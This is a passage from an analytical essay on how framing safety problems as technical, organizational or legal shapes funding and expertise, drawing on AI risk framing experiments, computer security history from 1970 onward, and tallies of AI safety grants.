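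### Existential risk and present harms

Critics of AI safety research similarly argue that talk of existential risk (AI escaping human control and causing a catastrophe such as extinction) distracts people, and perhaps grantmakers, from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public in three experiments with 10,800 people. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

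Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks from AI, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the result. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how large its impact would be.

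Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they raised AI's perceived capability to cause them by 0.18 points. The only result that suggested the headlines distracted people from present harms came in May, when the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. The June estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The June participants were all American, so this doesn't quite rule out an effect in Britain, but with 69 preregistered hypotheses across the three experiments, I would expect a few results like May's to arise by chance.

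Hoes and Gilardi's finding is good evidence against the claim that people have a fixed supply of worry, but a budget is fixed. If a foundation divides $12 million in proportion to its concern, which it scores at 8 for present harms and 4 for existential risk, present harms get $8 million. If concern about existential risk then doubles to 8 and concern about present harms stays the same, the grant for present harms falls to $6 million. The critics could therefore be right about the foundation's grants even if the finding is correct for every person who works there.

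### Who people hold responsible when AI fails

Many critics worry that calling an AI system "smart", or writing about how it "thinks", misleads people about what it can do and who is in charge of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 American adults in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like language. For example, one version described recommendation systems as "strongly influencing" what people buy, while the other said companies used the systems to influence those purchases.

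Before and after reading, participants considered short cases of harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself by responsibility. The researchers compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored human-like language having little or no effect on each of the three rankings. It also favored no effect on views about safety testing and AI's overall impact on society.

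This result may differ from the crash experiments, where naming the driver shifted blame, because people had to judge different things. Readers of the crash reports assigned blame for the death they had just read about, while Hou and colleagues asked about new cases with their own facts. A sentence can apparently influence how people see one incident without changing how they assign responsibility in general. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that human-like language could have an effect if people read it every day for years.

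A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society as much less positive and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. The data on confidence were about 37 times more probable if reading had an effect than if it had none. But the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, so the later ones may have drawn more doubtful answers. The evidence mildly favored no change in how much responsibility people gave to users or developers. If the loss of confidence is real, a frightening text can make people doubt a technical remedy without changing whom they blame.

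Surveys help show what people already believe when they enter these experiments. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, using scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in its output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began with a company's choices about design, data or release. Many wanted users and the public to help address the risks, along with government and industry. Organizational remedies often concern decisions that users never see, so the public may have trouble thinking of one unless somebody describes those decisions.

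Li and colleagues also cite two earlier surveys about different kinds of responsibility. In one, people overwhelmingly blamed developers or users when an algorithm caused harm. In the other, American adults generally gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. Both results can be right, but a funder who wanted to follow public opinion would reach different conclusions depending on which survey they used.

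### The missing experiment

Apart from the small hint about money in the donation experiment, all of this evidence concerns the first of the three steps, from a label to a preferred remedy. None of the experimenters asked participants who was competent to carry out a remedy. No one appears to have run an experiment in which grant reviewers, investors or engineers considered the same safety failure under technical, organizational and legal labels. The policy school alumni are the closest substitute, but they chose between policies, not applicants.

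Labels could influence professionals more or less than they influence the public. A reviewer who has read hundreds of proposals may not be swayed by a label, or may use it to decide which proposals belong in the program. An engineer may already favor one remedy and keep favoring it however the problem is worded.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give every reviewer the same incident report with a randomly chosen technical, organizational or legal summary, then ask them to divide a fixed budget among the same proposals. Finding enough reviewers would be harder. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 55 percent, the size of the first carbon tax result, researchers would need about 160 people for each label, or 480 in total. A specialized field may not have that many grant reviewers, but each could judge several incidents under different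 labels, which would reduce the number needed.

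## Software security from 1970 to the present

Computer security has had several labels since 1970, and there is evidence about who paid for each remedy and who got the work. Its history is a rough substitute for the missing experiment, which would change only the label, but the facts often changed too. Security also differs from most kinds of safety because somebody is usually trying to cause the harm, so a remedy can stop working once attackers adapt.

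### Proofs for the Pentagon

By the late 1960s one computer could serve many people at once, and the US military wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without clearance also used. Its existing safeguards were mostly organizational. It could guard the room, clear every user to the highest level, or run secret and ordinary work at different times. In 1970 a Defense Department task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation concluded that security would require a combination of hardware, software, guards, vetted staff and administrative rules.

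Two years later, the consultant James P. Anderson wrote a report for the Air Force that concentrated on the machine's design. Its best-known idea is the reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data. Nobody should be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it should be small enough to analyze completely. The usual alternative was to hire experts to break into a system and patch the holes they found, but this could never show how many remained.

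The demand for complete analysis led researchers to mathematics. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, funded by the Air Force, reduced secrecy to two main rules. A user may not read a file above their clearance, and a program with access to secrets may not write to a less secret file, because it could copy the secrets there. If a system starts in a permitted state and every operation obeys the rules, it can never reach a forbidden state. Researchers then tried to prove that real designs obeyed the rules. The military paid mathematicians and computer scientists at contractors such as MITRE, SRI and Honeywell to do this work.

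In 1983 the Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It set grades for systems from D, the lowest, to A1, which required a formal proof about the design. Government staff evaluated the systems.

Proving that systems were secure did not create much demand for them. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building a system to meet the A1 standard, then cancelled it in 1990, largely because the company expected too few sales. Lower ratings were easier to get but provided less assurance. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating in 1995, but only for a computer with no network connection.

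The three-step account fits the beginning of this history, since describing the problem as technical brought in people who could do proofs, and then money for them. But the military's needs also determined what "security" meant. Bell and LaPadula's rules protect secrets, but they don't keep a bank's records correct or a hospital's computers running. In the essay collection *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024), the historian Aaron Gluck-Thaler argues that the priorities of states and corporations disproportionately affect the forms security expertise can take. The 1970s support that view, because a customer worried about other threats would probably have paid for other kinds of mathematics.

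### The worm of 1988

On November 2, 1988, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread to thousands of computers and brought much of the Internet to a halt. The worm exploited several technical flaws, including one in a program that accepted more text than it had room for, which let the excess overwrite the computer's instructions about what to do next. The incident was also treated as a legal problem. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received probation, community service and a fine.

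The most lasting new institution came from describing the problem as organizational. People at universities had stopped the worm by phoning and emailing people they knew, and sometimes could not tell whether a patch was itself a virus. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsored the Internet, then set up an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University (Slayton and Clarke, *Trusting Infrastructure*, 2020). The Defense Department announced the team, CERT/CC, on December 6, and it received its first call that night. Its main task was to be a trusted point of contact at any hour.

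This change of remedy affected who counted as competent. Richard Pethia, the manager, began with four people working part-time, and some of the original staff had no experience of computer security. Mark Zajicek, who had degrees in electrical engineering and bioengineering, answered the phones and passed problems to specialists. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw how this worked, joined in, and later became a leader in helping other teams start. A guide from the late 1990s advised new teams that following procedures and dealing professionally with callers mattered far more than technical experience. Specialists still did the technical analysis, however, and Pethia soon recruited more of them.

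The timing also fits the three-step account better than it fits reverse causation. DARPA acted within about five weeks, using people and phones already in place. In Australia, the work came before the funding. Hackers had used three universities' computers to attack American and European government sites, which raised concern about losing research funds, partly because NASA subsidized the country's network connection. In late 1992, the Australian government rejected the universities' application for a response team, but they started one anyway with very little money.

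Tractability is also part of the explanation, but in this case it favored the organizational remedy. The Internet's designers had built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and by 1988 revising its standards was much harder than staffing a phone line.

Companies then took up the work, and a shared service that public money had supported became something people could sell. By September 1996, 23 of the 59 members of the international forum of response teams were commercial, making business the largest group in a network that government and research teams had started. Several early leaders left public teams to found or join security firms.

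### Cash machines and bad incentives

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives, which the field had neglected, as from a lack of technical measures.

His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

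The lower spending puzzled Anderson for years. The economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss. This explains why the British banks spent badly, but not why they spent more. Some of their purchases may have been more useful for persuading a court than for preventing theft. The comparison covers only four countries, so other differences between the banks could also matter. Still, the machines were similar while the legal rules differed, which makes this comparison stronger than most in this history.

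Changing the burden of proof is a legal remedy that needs no new device, and lawyers and economists are the people qualified to design it. Anderson's other examples also led to remedies of this kind. A computer owner might spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but not $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Varian proposed making network operators pay for such attacks, so that they would press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves.

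Bad incentives also affect buyers, and Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof to explain how. Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called lemons, are worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't.

1. A buyer has an even chance of getting either kind, so a car is worth half of $3,000 plus half of $1,000, or $2,000.
2. Nobody will sell a $3,000 car for $2,000, so the owners of good cars withdraw and only lemons are for sale.
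3. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. No good cars change hands.

When software buyers can't judge security, they have little reason to pay extra for it. Suppose careful design adds $20 to the cost of each copy of a program and saves its buyer $50 in losses. Both sides would gain if the secure version cost $35 more. But a rival can skip the work, make the same security claims and charge the same price, so a sensible buyer won't pay the extra $35. The careful company then has to absorb the $20 or stop being careful. As a result, the market can provide very little security even when buyers care a lot about it.

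The Orange Book was one attempt to improve security through independent testing. Anderson thought it had an advantage because the government did the testing and relied on the results. Under its European equivalent, the seller paid a private laboratory to do the testing, and an international successor, the Common Criteria, kept this arrangement. Sellers could then look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and the approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. These cases are weak evidence about certificates in general, because disputed cases are where a failure is most likely. A study by Benjamin Edelman provided better evidence. It found that websites with a privacy certificate were more likely to invade their users' privacy than sites without one.

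### From 17 listeners to a discipline

Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that about 17 people came to hear an early paper on the subject at a conference in December 2001, though an earlier version had drawn a larger audience that October. Anderson and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security at Berkeley in June 2002. Attendance doubled the next year and had passed 100 by 2012. By then, people with doctorates in the subject had found influential jobs in the White House and elsewhere, and the US Department of Homeland Security was paying for a large project on the economics of cybercrime.

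The new discipline also affected the law. In a 2008 report for the European Union's network security agency, Anderson and three colleagues recommended requiring companies to disclose breaches of personal data. Most American states already had such laws. The European Commission adopted the idea, and the rule took effect in 2018 as part of the EU's data protection law.

Calling security an economic problem probably does not by itself explain the jobs and grants that followed. A 1991 report by the US National Research Council had already made part of Anderson's argument, in a chapter on why the security market had not worked well. No discipline followed, just as no car safety law followed Moynihan's 1959 article. By 2002, criminals had discovered the Internet, the attacks of September 11 had made security a public obsession, and a search engine helped Anderson and Varian find researchers who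 had written scattered earlier papers. Anderson attributes much of the field's growth to the expansion of the security industry after September 11, which gave researchers a target for criticism.

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft employees that security should come before new features, an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. (Trusted Computing, which Anderson attacked as a way to lock in customers, was a separate plan to add a security chip to personal computers.) Microsoft stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months, trained thousands of developers and put the cost at roughly $100 million. It later required security reviews before release. Much of this remedy was organizational, but Microsoft's own engineers did the work. Steve Lipner, one of the initiative's leaders, had managed the A1 project that Digital cancelled, so he stayed in demand as the preferred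 remedy changed.

Anderson's theory partly predicts the timing. When the first company to win a market can keep it, the rational policy is "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". By 2002 Microsoft had won its market and could turn to security. Two worms had also spread through its web server software in 2001, and the consultancy Gartner had told affected businesses to consider switching. Buyers still couldn't measure security well, but they could see this failure. The worms are a more likely reason for the $100 million in spending than a paper presented to 17 people.

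### Where the money went

The economists had the better arguments, but they did not shift British spending. The government allocated an extra £650 million to cybersecurity for 2011 to 2015. The intelligence agencies got the largest share, and Anderson reports that the police got £20 million, or about 3 percent.

Anderson thought the police deserved much more funding because a few gangs caused so much of the harm. In 2010, one network of hijacked computers called Rustock sent about a third of the world's spam and earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost roughly $1 billion worldwide. Rustock's share of that was about $333 million, or nearly $100 for each dollar the gang earned, so arresting the gang would be worthwhile even if it were quite expensive. Anderson blames the lack of police funding on the lobbying power of companies that sell spam filters.

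Police often can't arrest someone in a country that won't cooperate, which is a reasonable argument for favoring technical defenses. But legal action did not always require an arrest. In 2011 Microsoft got a US court order to seize the computers that controlled the Rustock spam network, and the network stopped sending spam.

Insurance is a clearer example of how law can create a market. In 2002, optimists expected insurers to sell billions of dollars of cover against online attacks each year, but by 2005 sales had not reached that level. The economist Rainer Böhme suggested several reasons, including that one worm could strike thousands of policyholders at once and that liability was hard to assign. Disclosure laws later helped by giving a breach a definite cost. A company that lost data on five million customers might have to write to all of them, which would cost $5 million at a dollar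 a letter. By 2024, according to the reinsurer Munich Re, cyber-insurance premiums had reached about $15 billion a year worldwide.

Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, and found that insurers and companies often put outside lawyers in charge of responding to a breach. The lawyers hire the technical investigators and sometimes tell them not to write a full report, because an opponent might obtain it in a lawsuit. This is perhaps the clearest case in this history of a legal description changing who is in charge. It also made the technical problem harder to fix, because engineers learn less from a breach when there is no full report.

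### Labels in a grant program's rules

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, required applicants to label their proposals by approach. Under its *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (2012), a proposal's title had to begin with one or more acronyms. TWC stood for the technical approach, and SBE for the social, behavioral and economic sciences. The first acronym affected how NSF would review the proposal.

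A proposal that listed SBE first had to advance social science as well as security. If it only applied existing social science, NSF suggested that it might belong under the technical label, as research on human factors. Technical proposals did not have to advance social science. Proposals labeled only SBE were not eligible for the largest grants, of up to $10 million, and had a basic limit of $1.2 million. NSF expected to make just two of those large grants that year, so the restriction probably cost social scientists little funding directly.

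The same rules especially encouraged proposals to design incentives, markets or institutions that would reduce attacks. Eleven years after Ross Anderson's paper, researchers taking its approach could apply to a program worth up to $74.5 million. An archived NSF letter, *Enabling Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) CISE-SBE Interdisciplinary Collaborations*, went further by asking for teams that included both computer scientists and social scientists.

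NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (2014) then opened every size of grant to proposals with only the social, behavioral and economic (SBE) label, although the largest size was now $3 million. It also added a label for hardware research with industry, and proposals under that label could not include SBE. By 2019 NSF had dropped the separate SBE label. Its *SaTC* rules for that year called cybersecurity a "socio-technical challenge" and listed social science as one of 16 suggested topics for its main research grants.

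This is a useful test because NSF changed the description with no obvious change in the technology. Funding stayed almost the same. The table shows what each part of NSF contributed to the program, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Computer science | Social sciences | Engineering and mathematics | Education | Social science share, excluding education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70.90 | 4.00 | 4.89 | 49.98 | 5.0% |
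| 2017 | 73.00 | 4.30 | 4.28 | 54.95 | 5.3% |
| 2018 | 70.50 | 4.00 | 4.74 | 55.09 | 5.0% |
| 2019 | 70.22 | 4.00 | 4.95 | 55.33 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 70.81 | 4.00 | 4.51 | 59.99 | 5.0% |

The 2016 figures come from NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*, a chapter of its budget request to Congress, and those for 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 come from the equivalent chapters reporting spending in those years. The share is almost the same in a wider count. In NSF's *Summary Tables*, the social sciences funded $5.74 million of the agency's $114.77 million in cybersecurity and privacy research in 2017, also 5.0 percent.

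The table shows contributions by directorate, NSF's term for its main divisions, rather than awards by discipline. A psychologist can win money from the computer science directorate, so social scientists may have received more than 5 percent. The table also starts several years too late to show whether the SBE label brought in money when NSF first introduced it. But it suggests that removing the label and calling the whole subject socio-technical had little effect on which directorate paid, perhaps because an administrator can set aside $4 million a year under either description.

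NSF's current rules, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, make "human aspects" one of five broad topics in a program of about $60 million a year. Social science has never had a more prominent place in the program's written rules. The program was still open in October 2026, and its listing (NSF, 2024) still included the social sciences among its sponsors.

Meanwhile, the part of NSF that pays for social science may disappear. Its funding fell by 40 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2026, while the budget of NSF's technology directorate rose by 46 percent (Widder, 2026, *IMHO*). President Trump's budget request for 2027 included no money for the social science directorate, and NSF proposed to close it and move some of its grants elsewhere. *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026) quotes an NSF spokesperson who said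 in August that the directorate "has not been shut down". However, a former program director there said that NSF was not replacing staff whose terms ended, and that without the directorate an application would be less likely to reach a reviewer with the right expertise. In November, researchers and faculty sued NSF over the planned closure (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*).

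NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) keeps the cybersecurity program as an NSF-wide investment. If the closure goes ahead, NSF could keep inviting research on human aspects of security after losing most of the people who know how to judge it. Social scientists could then lose the work even though nobody had relabelled cybersecurity.

### Who should pay for bad software

Most software licenses disclaim the maker's responsibility for losses. The economic case for changing this builds on the cash machine example. Suppose a flaw will cost a company's customers $10 million and the company $500,000 in lost sales, and fixing it would cost the company $2 million. The company won't pay for the fix. If a court would make it cover a quarter of its customers' losses, its expected loss rises to $3 million, and the fix becomes worthwhile.

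Opponents answer that all large programs have flaws and that the attacker causes the harm. Courts would need a standard for how much care is enough. Heavy liability could also drive out small companies and the volunteers who write open-source software. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration proposed a compromise that would hold software makers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions but give some protection to those that followed approved practices. Congress passed no such law before the administration left office.

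In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The technical fault was that its software expected 20 pieces of data, received instructions that used a 21st, and tried to read memory it should not have touched. An organizational remedy would have been to send the update to a few customers first. Delta Air Lines sought a legal remedy and sued, putting its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million.

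The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. As adopted, the Act requires companies to report flaws that attackers are exploiting from September 2026, and to meet its main requirements, including secure design and security updates, from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

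The Act stands to create work for engineers as well as lawyers, because engineers will do most of the work of keeping a list of a product's components, testing it and issuing updates. A law can therefore lead to funding for technical work even if nobody calls the problem technical. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, but they must pay an outside assessor for some of the riskier ones. Anderson criticized the Common Criteria for also having manufacturers pay their assessors. Regulators can penalize bad assessors, but he found in 2001 that the threat of losing a license had not been enough.

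### Flaws that a better language can remove

Programming languages provide the strongest evidence against an explanation based only on incentives. Programmers have written most operating systems in C and C++, which let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. The Morris worm exploited this kind of mistake in 1988, and CrowdStrike's software contained a related one in 2024. Microsoft said in 2019 that such mistakes caused about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. A memory-safe language prevents nearly all of them, either by preventing dangerous code from compiling or by stopping the program before it does damage.

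Ross Anderson's 2001 paper explains why removing a whole class of flaws is much better than finding them one at a time. In his example, Windows has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, which leaves a 99 percent chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10 percent, which doesn't follow from its own figures. The correction strengthens his argument.) As a possible solution, Anderson noted that if half of the dangerous bugs were of one type, a new compiler might remove them all.

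From 2019, Google wrote more and more of the new code for its Android phone software in memory-safe languages, including Rust. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Their number also fell, from 223 to fewer than 50 a year, so the percentage did not fall just because other flaws became more common. Google did not have to rewrite most of the old code. Andy Ozment, one of Anderson's students, had found in the 2000s that software becomes more secure with age, because people gradually find and fix its flaws. If half of the old flaws disappear every two years and new code adds none, only an eighth are left after six years.

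No court had to make Google liable, and users did not have to become better judges of security. The remedy also meets Weinberg's test for a technological fix, because a few thousand programmers, rather than billions of phone owners, had to change their habits. It does not address stolen passwords, fraud or mistakes in a program's logic.

The order of events favors tractability as the explanation, because much of the money and official support came after Rust, a memory-safe programming language, had been shown to work. Rust began as one programmer's side project at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and reached its first stable version in 2015. It offered memory safety without the loss of speed that had kept older safe languages out of operating systems. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others helped set up a foundation to support it in 2021. The US National Security Agency recommended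 memory-safe languages in 2022, and DARPA announced a program to translate old C code into Rust in 2024.

Incentives still help explain the long wait. Safe languages had existed for decades, and a faster one might have arrived sooner if somebody had been willing to pay for it. Anderson argued that companies such as Microsoft won markets by making work easier for outside developers, and strict rules make it harder. Google had a stronger reason to act because it has to issue the patches when Android fails. Rust is also free, so Google could not sell it, and this technical remedy did not depend on investors who wanted a product.

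### How far one history can go

The newer labels did not replace the technical one. Response teams, economists, lawyers and engineers all gained work after 1988, and computer science still supplied almost 90 percent of the NSF program's money outside education. At least for growing fields, this counts against Abbott's claim that one profession usually gains at another's expense. The pattern could be different in a field with a fixed budget.

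In most of these episodes the facts changed along with the description. DARPA had just seen the Internet stop, and Google had a programming language that did not exist in 1988. In the cash machine comparison, the technology was roughly the same, but the law itself differed rather than how people described the problem. NSF's change of labels is the closest to a change in wording alone, and it had no visible effect on which directorate paid. However, that was one program in one agency, and the agency could decide each directorate's contribution before any proposals arrived.

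The history also leaves out most of the failures. People remember the 17 listeners because a discipline followed. A fairer test would take every new explanation of insecurity that researchers proposed around 2001, including those that attracted no money, and count how many led to grants and jobs.

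## Where AI safety grants go

AI safety has no equivalent of the NSF budget tables, which made it possible to check whether relabeling moved money in cybersecurity. Most of its grants come from private foundations, which report them late, incompletely or not at all. There are two public attempts to add up the money. Their compilers had to choose a label for each grant, and one such choice can move hundreds of millions of dollars from one heading to another.

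### Two public tallies

Manifund, a small grant platform, regularly updates its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists donations by funder. On November 1, the bulletin's entries for the 13 main funders added up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounted for 72 percent of the 2025 money.

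These totals are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder on the list gives to another. Coefficient's public database omits several of its largest grants, and one fund's figure for 2026 comes from private communications. In a post introducing the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, its compiler admitted to having known little about the funding landscape beforehand. A larger problem is that the bulletin sorts money by funder rather than by what it pays for. Manifund also runs a database called Trace, which covers $3.5 billion in grants and sorts them by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the tags and they may be wrong.

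The other tally is a dataset of the field's history from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler recorded 323 events involving 129 people and organizations, and gave each event a year, a source, a confidence rating and one of 18 directions, such as interpretability or governance. Seventy-nine of the entries are itemized grants, worth $763.6 million. The compiler sensibly counted these grants separately from venture capital, donors' annual totals and pledges. The FTX Future Fund, for example, pledged about $160 million at its launch but had paid only $18.7 million to named AI safety groups when its parent company collapsed in 2022.

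The dataset has only 79 entries, though some cover a whole year of a fund's giving. Coefficient's public lists show 232 grants for 2025 alone. The dataset also lists budgets that governments have announced and money that charities have already received as the same kind of entry. Its compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones, which explains part of the apparent growth.

### What the funders report

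The funders' own figures are better, although each funder draws the boundary of its subject differently.

| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in preparation in June 2026 | "AI resilience" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million in 2025, $63.1 million in the main round of 2026 | Mostly the risk of extinction from AI |
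| UK government | About $159 million | The taskforce that became its AI institute, and a pooled research fund |
| ARIA, a UK research agency | $74 million | One program, Safeguarded AI |
| Canada | $36.5 million over five years | Its AI safety institute |
| Australia | $19.7 million over four years | Its AI safety institute |

Coefficient Giving's figures come from its September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. They are commitments, and the description does not mention AI policy, which the foundation also funds. The historical dataset lists about $28 million from the foundation for technical safety in 2024, a sixth of what the foundation now reports for that year under its wider heading. This undermines one of the dataset's main findings, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset's government entries total about $339 million over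 all years, less than the $519 million that Coefficient alone committed in 2024 and 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has deliberately changed how it describes the problem of AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba recalled that the company's early team expected success to depend mainly on technical alignment, which the foundation now considers "only one part of the puzzle". He drew a comparison with fire, which societies made safer through hydrants, fire departments and building codes as well as better materials. The foundation's grants go to four areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

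By November the foundation had not published the list of grants, so it is unclear whether this broader description moved money away from engineers. But most of the work it describes for the first two areas is technical, such as air cleaning, protective equipment and tools for patching software. Outside the resilience program, OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations, about $195,000 each. Few people would call these grants AI safety funding, though a union or a school might.

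The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* has the most detailed figures for 2025, because it lists every grantee and which group of reviewers backed each one. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, paid for that round. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026.

### How coding decides the answer

The historical dataset lists $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023 and $18.4 million for governance, so technical work received 57 percent of the combined total. That share leaves out field-building, which received $326.1 million in grants over all years, more than any other direction.

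These figures cover different funders and years. The two amounts for 2023 add up to $43 million, close to the roughly $46 million that the dataset lists for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that year. They can't cover the whole field, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $42.3 million in 2023 and the British government announced £100 million. The field-building figure covers every funder and every year, so a ratio between it and the 2023 amounts would be meaningless.

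A calculation on the itemized grants alone goes like this:

1. Of the $763.6 million, $83.6 million has no specific direction, which leaves $680.0 million.
2. Field-building takes $326.1 million of that, so all the other directions share $353.9 million.
3. Assume, purely for illustration, that technical work gets 57 percent of the $353.9 million, as in the figures for 2023. That is about $202 million.
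4. Decide what field-building is.

| Treatment of field-building | Technical share |
|---|---|
| Count all of it as non-technical | 30% |
| Count only the British taskforce as technical | 48% |
| Leave field-building out of the total | 57% |
| Count all of it as technical | 78% |

Field-building is 48 percent of the $680 million, so counting all of it as technical rather than non-technical raises the technical share by 48 percentage points, however the rest is divided. This is true even if the assumption in step 3 is badly wrong.

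The British government's £100 million (about $125 million) paid for a taskforce that hired researchers to test AI models. The dataset inconsistently counts this taskforce as field-building but the Canadian and Australian institutes, which resemble the British one, as evaluations. Counting the taskforce under evaluations would raise that category from $96.7 million to about $222 million, cut field-building to about $201 million, and make evaluations the largest direction in the field. The dataset would also no longer show evaluations as having no grants before 2024.

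Grants that pay for several things are hard to classify, even for a more careful coder. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), one package of commitments will let FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, double its technical team to more than 30 researchers, start a technical governance division, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. The announcement does not divide the money among the four, and a coder who goes by FAR.AI's reputation will put all of it under technical research.

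An organization's reputation can also be out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did mathematical work on alignment for about a decade, then turned to communications and policy in 2024. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for it in general support. Only two of the fund's grantees that year have "legal" in their names, and together they got $251,000, or 0.7 percent of the round. Adding 14 other groups that work mainly on policy brings the share to 27 percent, and adding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute brings it to 32 percent. All three percentages are defensible estimates of the share that went to legal and governance work.

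### How a label gets into a grant program

The way a call for proposals labels a problem can affect who applies. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited work on policy, law and international coordination. Another of its calls, which ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) passed on to researchers at Arizona State University, offers $10–30 million for health and wellbeing as AI advances. It excludes the development of new AI tools, so a software engineer's idea for a diagnostic app would not qualify.

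Technical calls for proposals are often open to more disciplines than they appear to be. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations set up, asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals and sharing over $5 million. Most are building tests or monitors, but the University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Researchers can get technical funding to study institutions and human behavior if they present them as something to measure.

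The Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, has pooled over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. At its launch in July 2025 it offered grants of up to £1 million, plus computing power, for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Its research agenda includes game theory and cognitive science as well as interpretability. An economist who models how one agent might check another therefore has a good chance of a grant, but a lawyer who wants to make developers liable for accidents does not, even though liability could also lead companies to build safer systems.

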